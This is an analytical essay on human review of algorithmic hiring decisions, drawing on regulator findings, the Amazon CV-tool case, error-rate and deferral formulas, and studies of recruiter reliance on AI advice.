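Opacity gives employers reasons to involve people more, one of which is that they may have to explain a rejection. At MultiCo, some applicants complained that they did not recognise themselves in the results of the games. One wrote that his results were inaccurate and demanded that the company delete his data. The HR manager did so, which ended the dispute without anyone having to explain the result. But deleting the data would be a poor answer in court, where an employer may have to say why it preferred another candidate.

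A recruiter who reads the file can supply a reason, for example that the applicant has never led a shift. If the recruiter reached this view independently, the firm has an explanation it can defend. But if the recruiter saw the 0.46 first and then looked for a justification, the reason is only another post-hoc explanation, possibly less faithful than one from software. An employer that wants human involvement to help justify its decisions therefore needs it before the decision is settled.

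Employers do not always feel this pressure. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reports in its *Key findings* that employers often gave candidates only general information about their recruitment software, or referred them to another company's privacy policy. The ICO says this was mostly because many of these employers did not believe their software was making decisions, so they saw no need to explain its logic. Many did have a standard procedure for contesting a rejection, but it brings in a person only for candidates who complain.

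Employers may also keep people involved because they cannot predict where a model will fail. A recruiter who reads files might notice a fault nobody foresaw, such as the misread foreign qualifications. As a similar precaution, MultiCo's HR team had its own staff score recorded video interviews on a standard form because it did not yet consider the software's ratings reliable. Doubts about reliability explain this decision better than opacity does, although a rating's reliability is harder to judge without knowing what the rating is based on.

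Recruiters' own distrust can have the same effect. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 15 recruiters and HR professionals who used AI hiring software. The software helped them process candidates efficiently and find a wider range of people, but lack of trust was a drawback in searching for candidates.

At MultiCo, distrust grew as results came in. The data scientists discovered that some applicants had gone through without the algorithm's assessment, and that one recruiter had used the wrong algorithm for a week. The algorithm would have rejected the only applicant who received an offer for the sales programme in Spain, and human assessors turned down applicants with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked at all, while the data team's manager questioned the human assessment.

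With an interpretable model, they could have seen what they disagreed about, such as how much extraversion should count. They still could not have used it to tell who was right, because MultiCo never saw how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job.

Some managers at MultiCo feared that the algorithm would select people who were all alike, so they began to concentrate on qualities it did not measure. One manager looked at whether candidates who took the lead also let others speak. This seems a sensible use of a human assessor, and it required only a rough idea of what the model measured.

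Developers can come to need human expertise as well. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), a two-year study by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, follows the developers of a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers set out to get the experts "out the loop", but ended up with a method that combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge. The researchers attribute the change to what developers and experts learned from each other, so opacity was at most one factor in this move towards more involvement.

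### Review that exists on paper

An employer under pressure both to reduce and to increase human involvement can appear to satisfy both demands by having a person approve the model's recommendations. The process stays fast, and the employer can say that a human decided. Nominal involvement can arise this way without anyone intending to deceive.

The ICO found something similar among British employers. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the regulator gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers volunteered, and the ICO neither audited them nor studied what happened to their candidates. If employers with more to hide did not volunteer, practice elsewhere may be worse.

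Most of the employers thought their software only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand who went through to the next stage. But the ICO concludes in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, that in practice the software was making decisions on its own. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applicants. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the lowest-scoring applicants.

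The chapter describes a manager who sees a red, amber or green rating for each candidate and can open the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated in law, even though a person clicked to reject each candidate.

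The number of red candidates is a better explanation than opacity for why this manager did not review them, since their answers were one click away. The ICO also observes that such tools exist to reduce human labour. Still, a red label does not show which of several thousand rejected people might deserve a second look.

This pattern also affects which of the model's mistakes people find. When the model overrates a candidate, it gives them a green label and a manager reads their answers and probably meets them, but no one reviews a candidate who gets a red label because the model underrated them. A firm could therefore interview carefully and hire well without ever correcting a wrongful rejection.

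Official statistics may miss much of this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites 2024 government surveys in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large firms among them, reported automated decision-making. Among organisations that had adopted AI for any purpose, 84% said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that full automation is rare because people remain involved. Its own recruitment findings give reason to doubt this, since most of those employers used the same label wrongly. Some employers are more open about full automation. In a survey cited in the recruitment report, by the background-checking company Zinc, 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

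MultiCo's recruiters also faced a conflict that more time would not have resolved. Their employer wanted a person in every step so that someone could correct the model, but it also wanted a fixed threshold so that everyone faced the same standard. Recruiters could correct a result only by breaking the consistency that the HR manager wanted to protect, and if they applied the threshold exactly, they added nothing to the software. An employer that treats every override as an inconsistency will tend to get nominal involvement, even if its recruiters have enough time and understand the model. To avoid this, it would have to say in advance which kinds of exception it wants, such as when a qualification has been misread.

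Outsiders may find it harder to object to an algorithmic decision once a person has signed it. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 212 publications and argues that hiring software is gaining legitimacy while making decisions harder to trace. It builds on the sociologist Joan Acker's view that people question unequal practices only when they can see them. A recruiter's name at the bottom of a rejection letter could add to that legitimacy, but the candidate still wouldn't know how the recruiter used the software's score.

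### Giving up the model

A firm that cannot accept an opaque model could replace it with an interpretable one, as Rudin recommends, or stop using a model. The best-known withdrawal is Amazon's, which Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. In 2014 a team there began building software to rate CVs from one to five stars, training the models on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

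Amazon's engineers edited the software to treat those terms neutrally, but they could not be sure that it wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Opacity contributed to this outcome because the engineers could fix the faults they had found but could not check the whole model for others, as they could have with a five-item checklist.

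The original problem, though, was bias from the training data rather than opacity, and the engineers had been able to detect that bias. Reuters also reported that the software often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which might have been enough to end the project. Human involvement does not seem to have saved it. According to the people Reuters spoke to, recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

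Some employers that the ICO contacted had stopped using automated recruitment simply because they no longer had a business need for it.

Fairness concerns seem to lead organisations to stop using algorithms less often than one might expect. *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (King's Business School, 2026) describes Elisabeth Kelan's interviews with 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers in several countries. Many acknowledged that hiring software could discriminate, but they rarely opposed its use. They tended to talk instead about legal exposure, brand damage, audits or human review, and generally presented the audits and review as ways to keep using the technology.

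## When a reviewer lowers the error rate, and which cases to refer

Adding human review to a hiring model can create mistakes as well as remove them, because the reviewer may overturn correct outputs. Whether the total number of mistakes rises or falls depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the reviewer chooses which outputs to change.

### The override condition

Suppose a model errs in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors and overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. There are only two possible decisions, such as interview or reject, so overturning a wrong one always produces a right one. The remaining errors are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

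error after review = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means the reviewer must make more good overrides than bad ones.

At the firm with 10,000 applicants, a model with an error rate of 0.20 makes 2,000 mistakes. If *h* is 0.40, the recruiters correct 800 of them. If they also overturn 5% of the 8,000 correct outputs, they add 400 mistakes, and the error rate falls to 0.16. If they overturn 15%, they add 1,200 and the rate rises to 0.24, so the firm has paid for a review that made its decisions worse. The break-even value of *f* is 0.10, at which the recruiters add 800 mistakes, as many as they remove.

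A more accurate model leaves a reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil.

| Model's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn an error than a correct output | Break-even *f* if *h* is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.171 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.021 |

Recruiters who correct 40% of a model's errors and overturn 5% of its correct outputs lower the error rate if the model errs 20% of the time. If the firm replaces it with a model that errs 10% of the time and the recruiters correct and overturn outputs at the same rates, they raise the error rate from 10% to 10.5%.

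Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same condition and a limit on overrides that a firm can check using the override rate and the model's accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who overrides more than 20% of its outputs must lower accuracy, because only 10% of the outputs are wrong, so most of the overrides are mistakes. Below that limit, a firm can learn little from the override rate. When a model gets seven out of ten decisions right and a reviewer overrides three, the final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which three.

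Reviewers in experiments often don't tell right recommendations from wrong ones well enough to improve on an accurate model. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of wrong recommendations and 18.4% of correct ones. At those rates, review lowers the error rate only if the model is wrong more than about 34% of the time. People might behave differently with a better model, but they don't always defer to one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment with a model that was right 90% of the time. Participants who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time, even though they also had information about its accuracy and confidence. The overrides that introduced errors must have outnumbered those that corrected them by about 14 per 100 decisions.

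### Sensitivity and caution

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the model, so *h* is the reviewer's hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Each output gives the reviewer some reason, strong or weak, to suspect an error. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

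Two things then determine *h* and *f*. One is sensitivity, or how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The other is response bias, or how much evidence the reviewer needs before overriding. The standard formulas are:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

response bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If *h* is 0.40, *d′* is 1.39 when *f* is 0.05 and 0.78 when *f* is 0.15. A higher *c* means a more cautious reviewer.

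A manager can change recruiters' caution with an instruction or a bonus. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, people can adjust how much evidence they require according to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. Sensitivity is harder to change. Suppose the firm tells the recruiters with a *d′* of 0.78 to override only when they are nearly certain. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, they can at best correct about 8% of errors while overturning 1.5% of correct outputs. Their review then no longer raises the error rate, but it lowers it only from 20% to about 19.5%.

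Opacity lowers sensitivity by hiding clues that an output is wrong, such as the zero that the checklist shows beside "qualification". With the tree ensemble, an applicant assessed wrongly and one assessed correctly can both score 0.46, and the recruiter can't tell them apart without opening their files. If all wrong outputs looked like correct ones, *h* would equal *f*, and review would worsen any model that is right more than half the time. The CV provides other clues, so extra time to read it can partly make up for opacity. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers may miss clues because of poor training, motivation or attention.

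Showing people more about the model does not necessarily make them more sensitive to its errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to judge from 14 short biographies whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters face a similar task when they search for candidates online. Everyone got the same recommendations from the model, eight of which were correct. One group also saw job-related words highlighted, such as "research", and another saw words associated with gender highlighted.

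Participants who saw no highlighted words were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% for those who saw job-related words highlighted and 58.0% for those who saw gendered words highlighted. These differences could be due to chance. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more recommendations, both correct and incorrect ones. The highlighting seems to have changed how readily people overrode the model without helping them see when it was wrong.

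*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a smaller experiment, in which 48 people made parole decisions. Charts of the model's bias led to significantly fairer decisions than the model's advice alone, but they did not significantly reduce automation bias.

A recommendation can also change how people judge a case. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in word puzzles. People who received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who worked without AI, although the groups did not differ detectably in accuracy or sensitivity. Knowing more about the task increased sensitivity but did not prevent this shift. People who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, needed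 about as much evidence as those without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

If recruiters respond the same way, they might pass a file marked "interview" on weaker evidence than an unmarked one. A firm that tracked only overall accuracy could miss this, because fewer wrongful rejections might offset the extra unsuitable candidates.

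### Sending only some cases to a person

The firm could let the model decide most cases and refer the rest to recruiters. Leaving recruiters to spot the doubtful cases themselves may not work well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when an automatic classifier should decline to decide. For personnel decisions, Chow's rule comes down to comparing two expected costs. If the model has a probability *p* of being wrong about an applicant and an error costs *C*, leaving the case to the model costs *pC* on average. If a recruiter errs with probability *q* and a review costs *r*, referring it costs *qC* + *r*. The firm should refer the case when *pC* is greater than *qC* + *r*, or equivalently:

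*p* > *q* + *r*/*C*

Suppose an error costs 500 euros, a review costs 20 euros and recruiters are wrong 15% of the time. The threshold for referring a case is then a model error risk of 0.15 + 20/500, or 19%. Referring a case costs 95 euros on average (75 for the recruiter's possible error and 20 for the review). If the model has a 10% chance of error, accepting its output costs 50 euros on average, so the firm should accept it. At 30%, accepting costs 150 euros, so the firm should refer the case.

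*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses the rule as a range of probabilities. If the firm's scores were true probabilities that applicants are suitable, it would reject those below 0.19, accept those above 0.81 and refer everyone in between to a recruiter, including the Turkish applicant, who scored 0.46. But a score is not necessarily a probability. The pymetrics scores, for example, measure resemblance to current staff. Before using the rule, the firm would have to check whether about 46% of applicants who score 0.46 are suitable.

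*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the costs to differ between cases. If a wrongful dismissal costs 50,000 euros and a review costs 500, the threshold is 0.16. Making errors more expensive brings the threshold closer to the human error rate but never below it. On accuracy alone, even a very serious decision should not go to someone who is more likely than the model to get it wrong. A better argument for referring dismissals is that managers can question the employee. If that lowers their error rate to 5%, the threshold falls to 0.06.

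The formula should use the human error rate on referred cases, which are often harder than average. If recruiters misjudge 30% of those cases, the threshold rises from 0.19 to 0.34.

A reviewer who knows something the model does not can still be useless if the information would not change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing that person's view. Suppose the firm accepts applicants whose chance of being suitable is above 50%. If an applicant has a 5% chance and a good report from a recruiter would raise it only to 20%, the firm will reject them anyway and the review is wasted. For the applicant at 46%, a good report might raise the chance to 65% and a bad one might lower it to 30%. At 500 euros per error, hearing the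 report saves about 69 euros on average, well above the review's 20-euro cost.

Shah and colleagues illustrated this with chest X-rays read by a model and five radiologists. Among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's reading had no estimated decision value in 11.2% when both kinds of error counted equally. The figure rose to 97.4% when false alarms counted five times as much as missed diagnoses. So a firm that sends recruiters the cases on which they disagree most with the model may waste much of their time. Estimating the value of human opinions for each case worked better than picking the cases closest to the cutoff when those opinions could change many decisions, and about as well when they could change few.

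### Learning to defer

Chow's rule is often used with one average human error rate, but recruiters are better at some cases than others. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model to either make a prediction or pass the case to a particular expert. The training data include the expert's decisions. Training penalises the model for wrong predictions and for deferring cases the expert gets wrong, so it can learn which cases the expert judges reliably.

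Suppose the firm's recruiters are wrong about only 3% of foreign degrees but 30% of career gaps, while the model is wrong about 12% of the degrees and 25% of the gaps. With the average threshold of 0.19, the firm would refer the career gaps and leave the degrees to the model, when it should do the opposite. Referring a degree costs 35 euros on average, compared with 60 for leaving it to the model. Referring a career gap costs 170 euros, compared with 125. A system that had learned which cases these recruiters judge well could avoid both mistakes for as long as they stayed at the firm.

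Both methods can fail when the model is confident and wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors.

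The Turkish applicant was lucky to score close to the cutoff. Suppose 300 of the other applicants with misread qualifications score 0.05. Under the rule, this score means a 5% chance that rejecting them is a mistake, so no recruiter sees their files. If 60% of them are in fact suitable, each rejection costs the firm an expected 300 euros, while a referral would have cost 95. Rejecting the whole group therefore costs an expected 61,500 euros more than referring it, and the firm cannot detect this loss from the scores the rule uses.

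Shah and colleagues tested their own method for this weakness by distorting the model's probabilities enough to turn 50% into 73% or 27%. In one simulated setting, the method then recommended review in about half of the cases where review had no value. Training a model to defer can prevent such errors only if they can be identified from the training data. If the data label the applicants with misread degrees as correctly rejected, the system will learn to keep rejecting them.

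A firm could avoid relying on the model's confidence by having a person judge each case without seeing the model's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. Across ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure reached the correct answer 10.4 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. It was less useful for catching the AI's mistakes, because people's independent choices tended to resemble the AI's when the AI was wrong. The firm would also need people to judge all 10,000 applicants.

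### Why hiring resists the arithmetic

To calculate *e*, *h* or *f*, a firm has to know which outputs were wrong. A year after filling its 200 posts, it can estimate from performance how many of those hires were mistakes, but it can't estimate how many of its 9,800 rejections were, because it hasn't seen those applicants do the job.

The firm also sees the results of only some overrides. If recruiters overrule the model on 50 applicants it rejected and the firm hires them, it can find out that, say, 40 did well. But it never finds out whether recruiters were right to turn down applicants whom the model recommended. The 40 successes are also weak evidence about the rejections that recruiters left alone, because recruiters picked the rejected applicants who looked most promising.

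*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes a partial substitute for missing or unreliable outcomes. The model learns from experts' judgement on types of case they appear to judge consistently, and from observed outcomes elsewhere. In another version, experts decide the consistent cases and the model specialises in the others. This could help with warehouse supervisors if recruiters reliably recognised the relevant experience. But recruiters can also agree because they share a prejudice, and the model would then learn that prejudice.

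People may also disagree about what counts as an error. At MultiCo, the sales manager thought rejecting the intern was a mistake, while the HR team thought making an exception would have been one. Overriding the rejection would therefore raise *h* by the manager's standard and *f* by HR's. Langer and colleagues note that reviewers looking for unfair outputs also need a standard of fairness, which somebody has to choose.

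A shortage of places makes errors even harder to define. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants could do the job well, the firm must turn away at least 800 capable people. Rejecting one of them is arguably a mistake only if a weaker applicant got a place, so nobody can judge each decision right or wrong on its own. It is also unclear whose costs the 500 euros should include. A wrongful rejection may cost the firm very little if the next applicant is nearly as good, but it could cost the rejected person a year's income. Counting an applicant's loss of 5,000 euros as well would lower the referral threshold from 0.19 to about 0.154.

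### Interviews without enough evidence

Software can also refer a case because the applicant has not provided enough evidence, which does not require predicting job performance. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tests this on 540 interview answers written by a language model for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. The system checks each answer against three criteria. It advances the applicant if there is positive evidence for all three, rejects the applicant if there is evidence of poor practice on any of them, and otherwise refers the case. It therefore does not reject an applicant merely for not mentioning how they handle complaints.

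The full system also checks that each supporting quotation appears in the answer. It compares three wordings of the same answer and defers all three unless they lead to the same decision to advance or reject. Alsayed compared the full system with simpler methods on a final test set of 216 answers.

| Method | Share decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference | Answers deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
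| Numerical scores only | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 62 |
| Evidence categories | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) | 16 |
| Evidence categories and quotation check | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) | 21 |
| Full system with stability check | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) | 32 |

The full system disagreed with the reference less often than the evidence categories alone, but it deferred twice as many answers. Plain scoring had the lowest disagreement rate, perhaps because it deferred more of the difficult answers.

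The stability check deferred 11 answers that the system would otherwise have decided, and ten of those decisions had agreed with the reference. The ten came from five groups in which two versions advanced and the third was inconclusive. With the firm's costs, these deferrals would not be worthwhile, since only 9% of the decisions were apparently wrong and the threshold is 19%. In an earlier round, however, 11 of the 26 extra deferrals (42%) had disagreed with the reference, which would easily justify a review. The value of the check evidently varies a lot between sets of answers.

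These percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy. The same family of models wrote the answers and produced most of the reference judgements, and no independent experts checked them. A real applicant also gives only one version of an answer, so an employer would need software to reword it without changing its meaning.

Alsayed warns that "DEFER is not equivalent to effective human oversight." The experiment ended when the system deferred, and nobody reassessed the answers. An employer would have to make someone responsible for the deferred cases and give them a way to get more evidence, such as a follow-up question, and a procedure for challenging doubtful judgements. Without these, the 32 deferred answers could go to a recruiter who has no more information than the software had.

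## Whether human judgement improves hiring decisions

Researchers have compared people with formulas in selecting students and workers since at least the 1940s, and economists have more recently run field experiments with real applicants. The results are easy to misread because a hiring decision involves three jobs that different people or machines can do: gathering evidence, combining it into an overall judgement such as a score, and making the final choice. At the firm with 10,000 applicants, a recruiter might interview the applicant with the Turkish degree, a formula might weigh the interview rating against experience and licences, and a manager might make the final choice. Even if the formula weighs these facts better than the recruiter would, it does not follow that software should conduct the interview or that the manager should lose the power to overrule the formula.

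### Combining the evidence

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known comparison of ways to combine evidence. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, and covers 25 samples from 17 studies, the oldest from 1943. In each sample, a formula treated everyone's information in the same way, for instance by adding up test scores, while experts formed an overall impression from similar information. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had information that the formula left out. The meta-analysis measured how closely each set of predictions correlated with what happened later, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect.

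| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group of people predicts less well for the next group, and the strictest estimate allows for this. On that estimate, the formula has no advantage in predicting advancement or academic results other than grades, but it keeps a large advantage in predicting job performance. Suppose that half of a firm's applicants would do the job well, so that hiring at random would give 50 good hires in every 100. If the firm instead hires the top-rated 30%, and ratings and performance follow bell curves, it would get about 63 good hires in every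 100 when the correlation between the two is 0.28, and about 71 when it is 0.44.

Experts lose accuracy mainly through inconsistency. They may give a test result great weight for one applicant and hardly any for the next, and these adjustments tend to be wrong. Kuncel and colleagues cite research from 1970 and later showing that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements, which copies the weights the expert uses on average, predicts better than the expert does. The expert's general idea of what matters is useful, but departing from it case by case mostly adds noise.

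One exception was a study of 38 graduate students, in which the teaching staff's ratings predicted success better than the formula did. In all 16 workplace samples, however, the formula had the higher raw correlation. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, an earlier meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues covering human health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33–47% of the studies.

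The technology in these studies is outdated. The formulas were mostly simple sums or regressions, many of the samples had fewer than 150 people, and none of the studies tested anything like a language model. But the findings are more about people than about software, and people have not changed. Employers have not changed much either. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) report that practitioners seldom use mechanical combination, despite robust evidence that it matches or beats overall impressions.

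### Overruling a test

Few employers let a formula make the final choice. It is more common to show managers a score and let them override it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied this practice at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred.

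The firms paid for training that could take weeks, yet half of the workers who left had stayed no more than 99 days. The researchers therefore used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired before and after its introduction. New hires stayed about 25% longer with the test. Managers who had both the test and their own judgement thus did better than managers who had only interviews and CVs.

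To find out what managers' judgement contributed, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions. A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. The data covered about 91,000 hires and 445 managers, who on average made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher, their hires' stays were 6–7% shorter. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have had better hires.

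Some applicants who lost out to a lower-rated candidate were hired by the firm in a later month, which allows a direct comparison of how long the two stayed. Applicants rated green whom managers had passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

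Exceptions were not randomly assigned, so other explanations are possible. The data do not show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which every green applicant turned down an offer. But the result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. However, among the roughly one quarter of hires with data on output per hour, workers hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.

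The choice of outcome favours the test somewhat, because its vendor marketed it as a way to reduce turnover. The jobs also suited a test unusually well. Each worker did one task alone, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled and complex work. No firm in the study took the choice away from its managers. The findings give good reason to worry about managers who overrule the test often, but a manager who makes a few well-founded exceptions could still choose better than the test.

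### When better advice makes people check less

A reviewer's effort may depend on how good the model is. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, hired online at their usual rates. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to pick out the applicants whose mathematical ability was above a certain level, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a test of this ability, so the experiment had a right answer for every applicant, including the rejected ones.

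Recruiters were randomly assigned to receive either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew which kind they had, and they practised on eight applications with feedback. The main results come from the next 32 applications.

All three kinds of advice improved accuracy on average, but recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did better than those with the 85% accurate AI. The difference was statistically clear on a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, and less certain on a simple count of correct decisions. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the advice less often.

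Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in which checking takes effort, so people check only when the risk of error seems high enough. Suppose a recruiter thinks a careful check is worthwhile if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The recruiter then checks every decision from the 75% accurate AI but none from the 85% accurate one, and so gets 15% of the latter wrong. Under the model's simplifying assumption that careful checks always lead to the right answer, the better AI lowers the final accuracy from 100% to 85%.

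The result depends on that assumption. If careful checks are right only 80% of the time, the recruiter with the weaker AI ends up at 80% and the one with the better AI at 85%, so the better AI wins. Less effort does harm only where more effort would have improved the decision. Consistent with this, Dell'Acqua also found that experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's advantage. They were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helped when the advice was often wrong. With the 85% AI and the perfect one, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. For the override condition, this means that a firm that measures what share of errors its reviewers catch with one model cannot assume they will catch the same share with a better one.

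In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes Ethan Mollick, who wrote in a popular account of the experiment that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse even than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's own results contradict this. They also give employers little reason to buy a worse model. An employer would have to compare its recruiters' accuracy with that of the 85% AI alone, and could try other ways to keep people attentive, such as larger bonuses. The task was also artificial in that recruiters judged a single ability from a written file and never met anyone, so they had little opportunity to learn something the AI could not.

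*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The main difference between gains and losses was which had done better alone. Combining them tended to improve on people's results where people had outperformed the AI, but to worsen the AI's results where the AI had outperformed people.

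In one experiment, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. Combining people with AI also tended to reduce accuracy when the task was to decide between options. It worked better when the task was to create something, such as a text, though far fewer experiments covered creative work.

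Reviewing an applicant's score is a decision task, and the reviewer usually has no proven advantage over the model. In the experiments, both features were associated with the pair doing worse than the better of the two alone. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few resembled personnel work. Because today's models are stronger, more tasks are probably like the hotel reviews, where the model outperformed people, than like the birds, where people outperformed the model. An employer still needs to know how well its recruiters and its model each do alone before it can guess how well they will do together.

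### Letting software ask the questions

The evidence so far comes from hiring processes in which people conducted the interviews or there were no interviews. Kuncel and colleagues think people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it. Recent experiments have tested this view more stringently, because software can now hold a conversation.

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that filled customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters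 had predicted the opposite.

These percentages are of all the applicants in each group. The number who started and the number who stayed a month rose by almost the same proportion, so the additional hires seem to have been about as likely to stay as the others. The recruiters found more people to hire without an obvious loss of quality, at least over the first 30 days. The transcripts show that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job, which may explain this result. The experiment is therefore evidence for using software to interview applicants. It is not evidence against having people decide whom to hire, because people made all the decisions.

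Software that gathers evidence can also drive applicants away. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to an asynchronous interview, in which people record answers to set questions without talking to anyone. They invited others to a live video interview with a person, and asked a control group only to click a link to confirm their interest.

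In the control group, 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview, though only 94 people received that invitation, and 40% of those asked to record their answers. Among applicants with the top 10% of CV scores, 92% of the control group continued, compared with 44% of those asked to record answers. A firm that switched to recorded interviews might rate its candidates more accurately and still hire worse people, because so many good candidates had dropped out.

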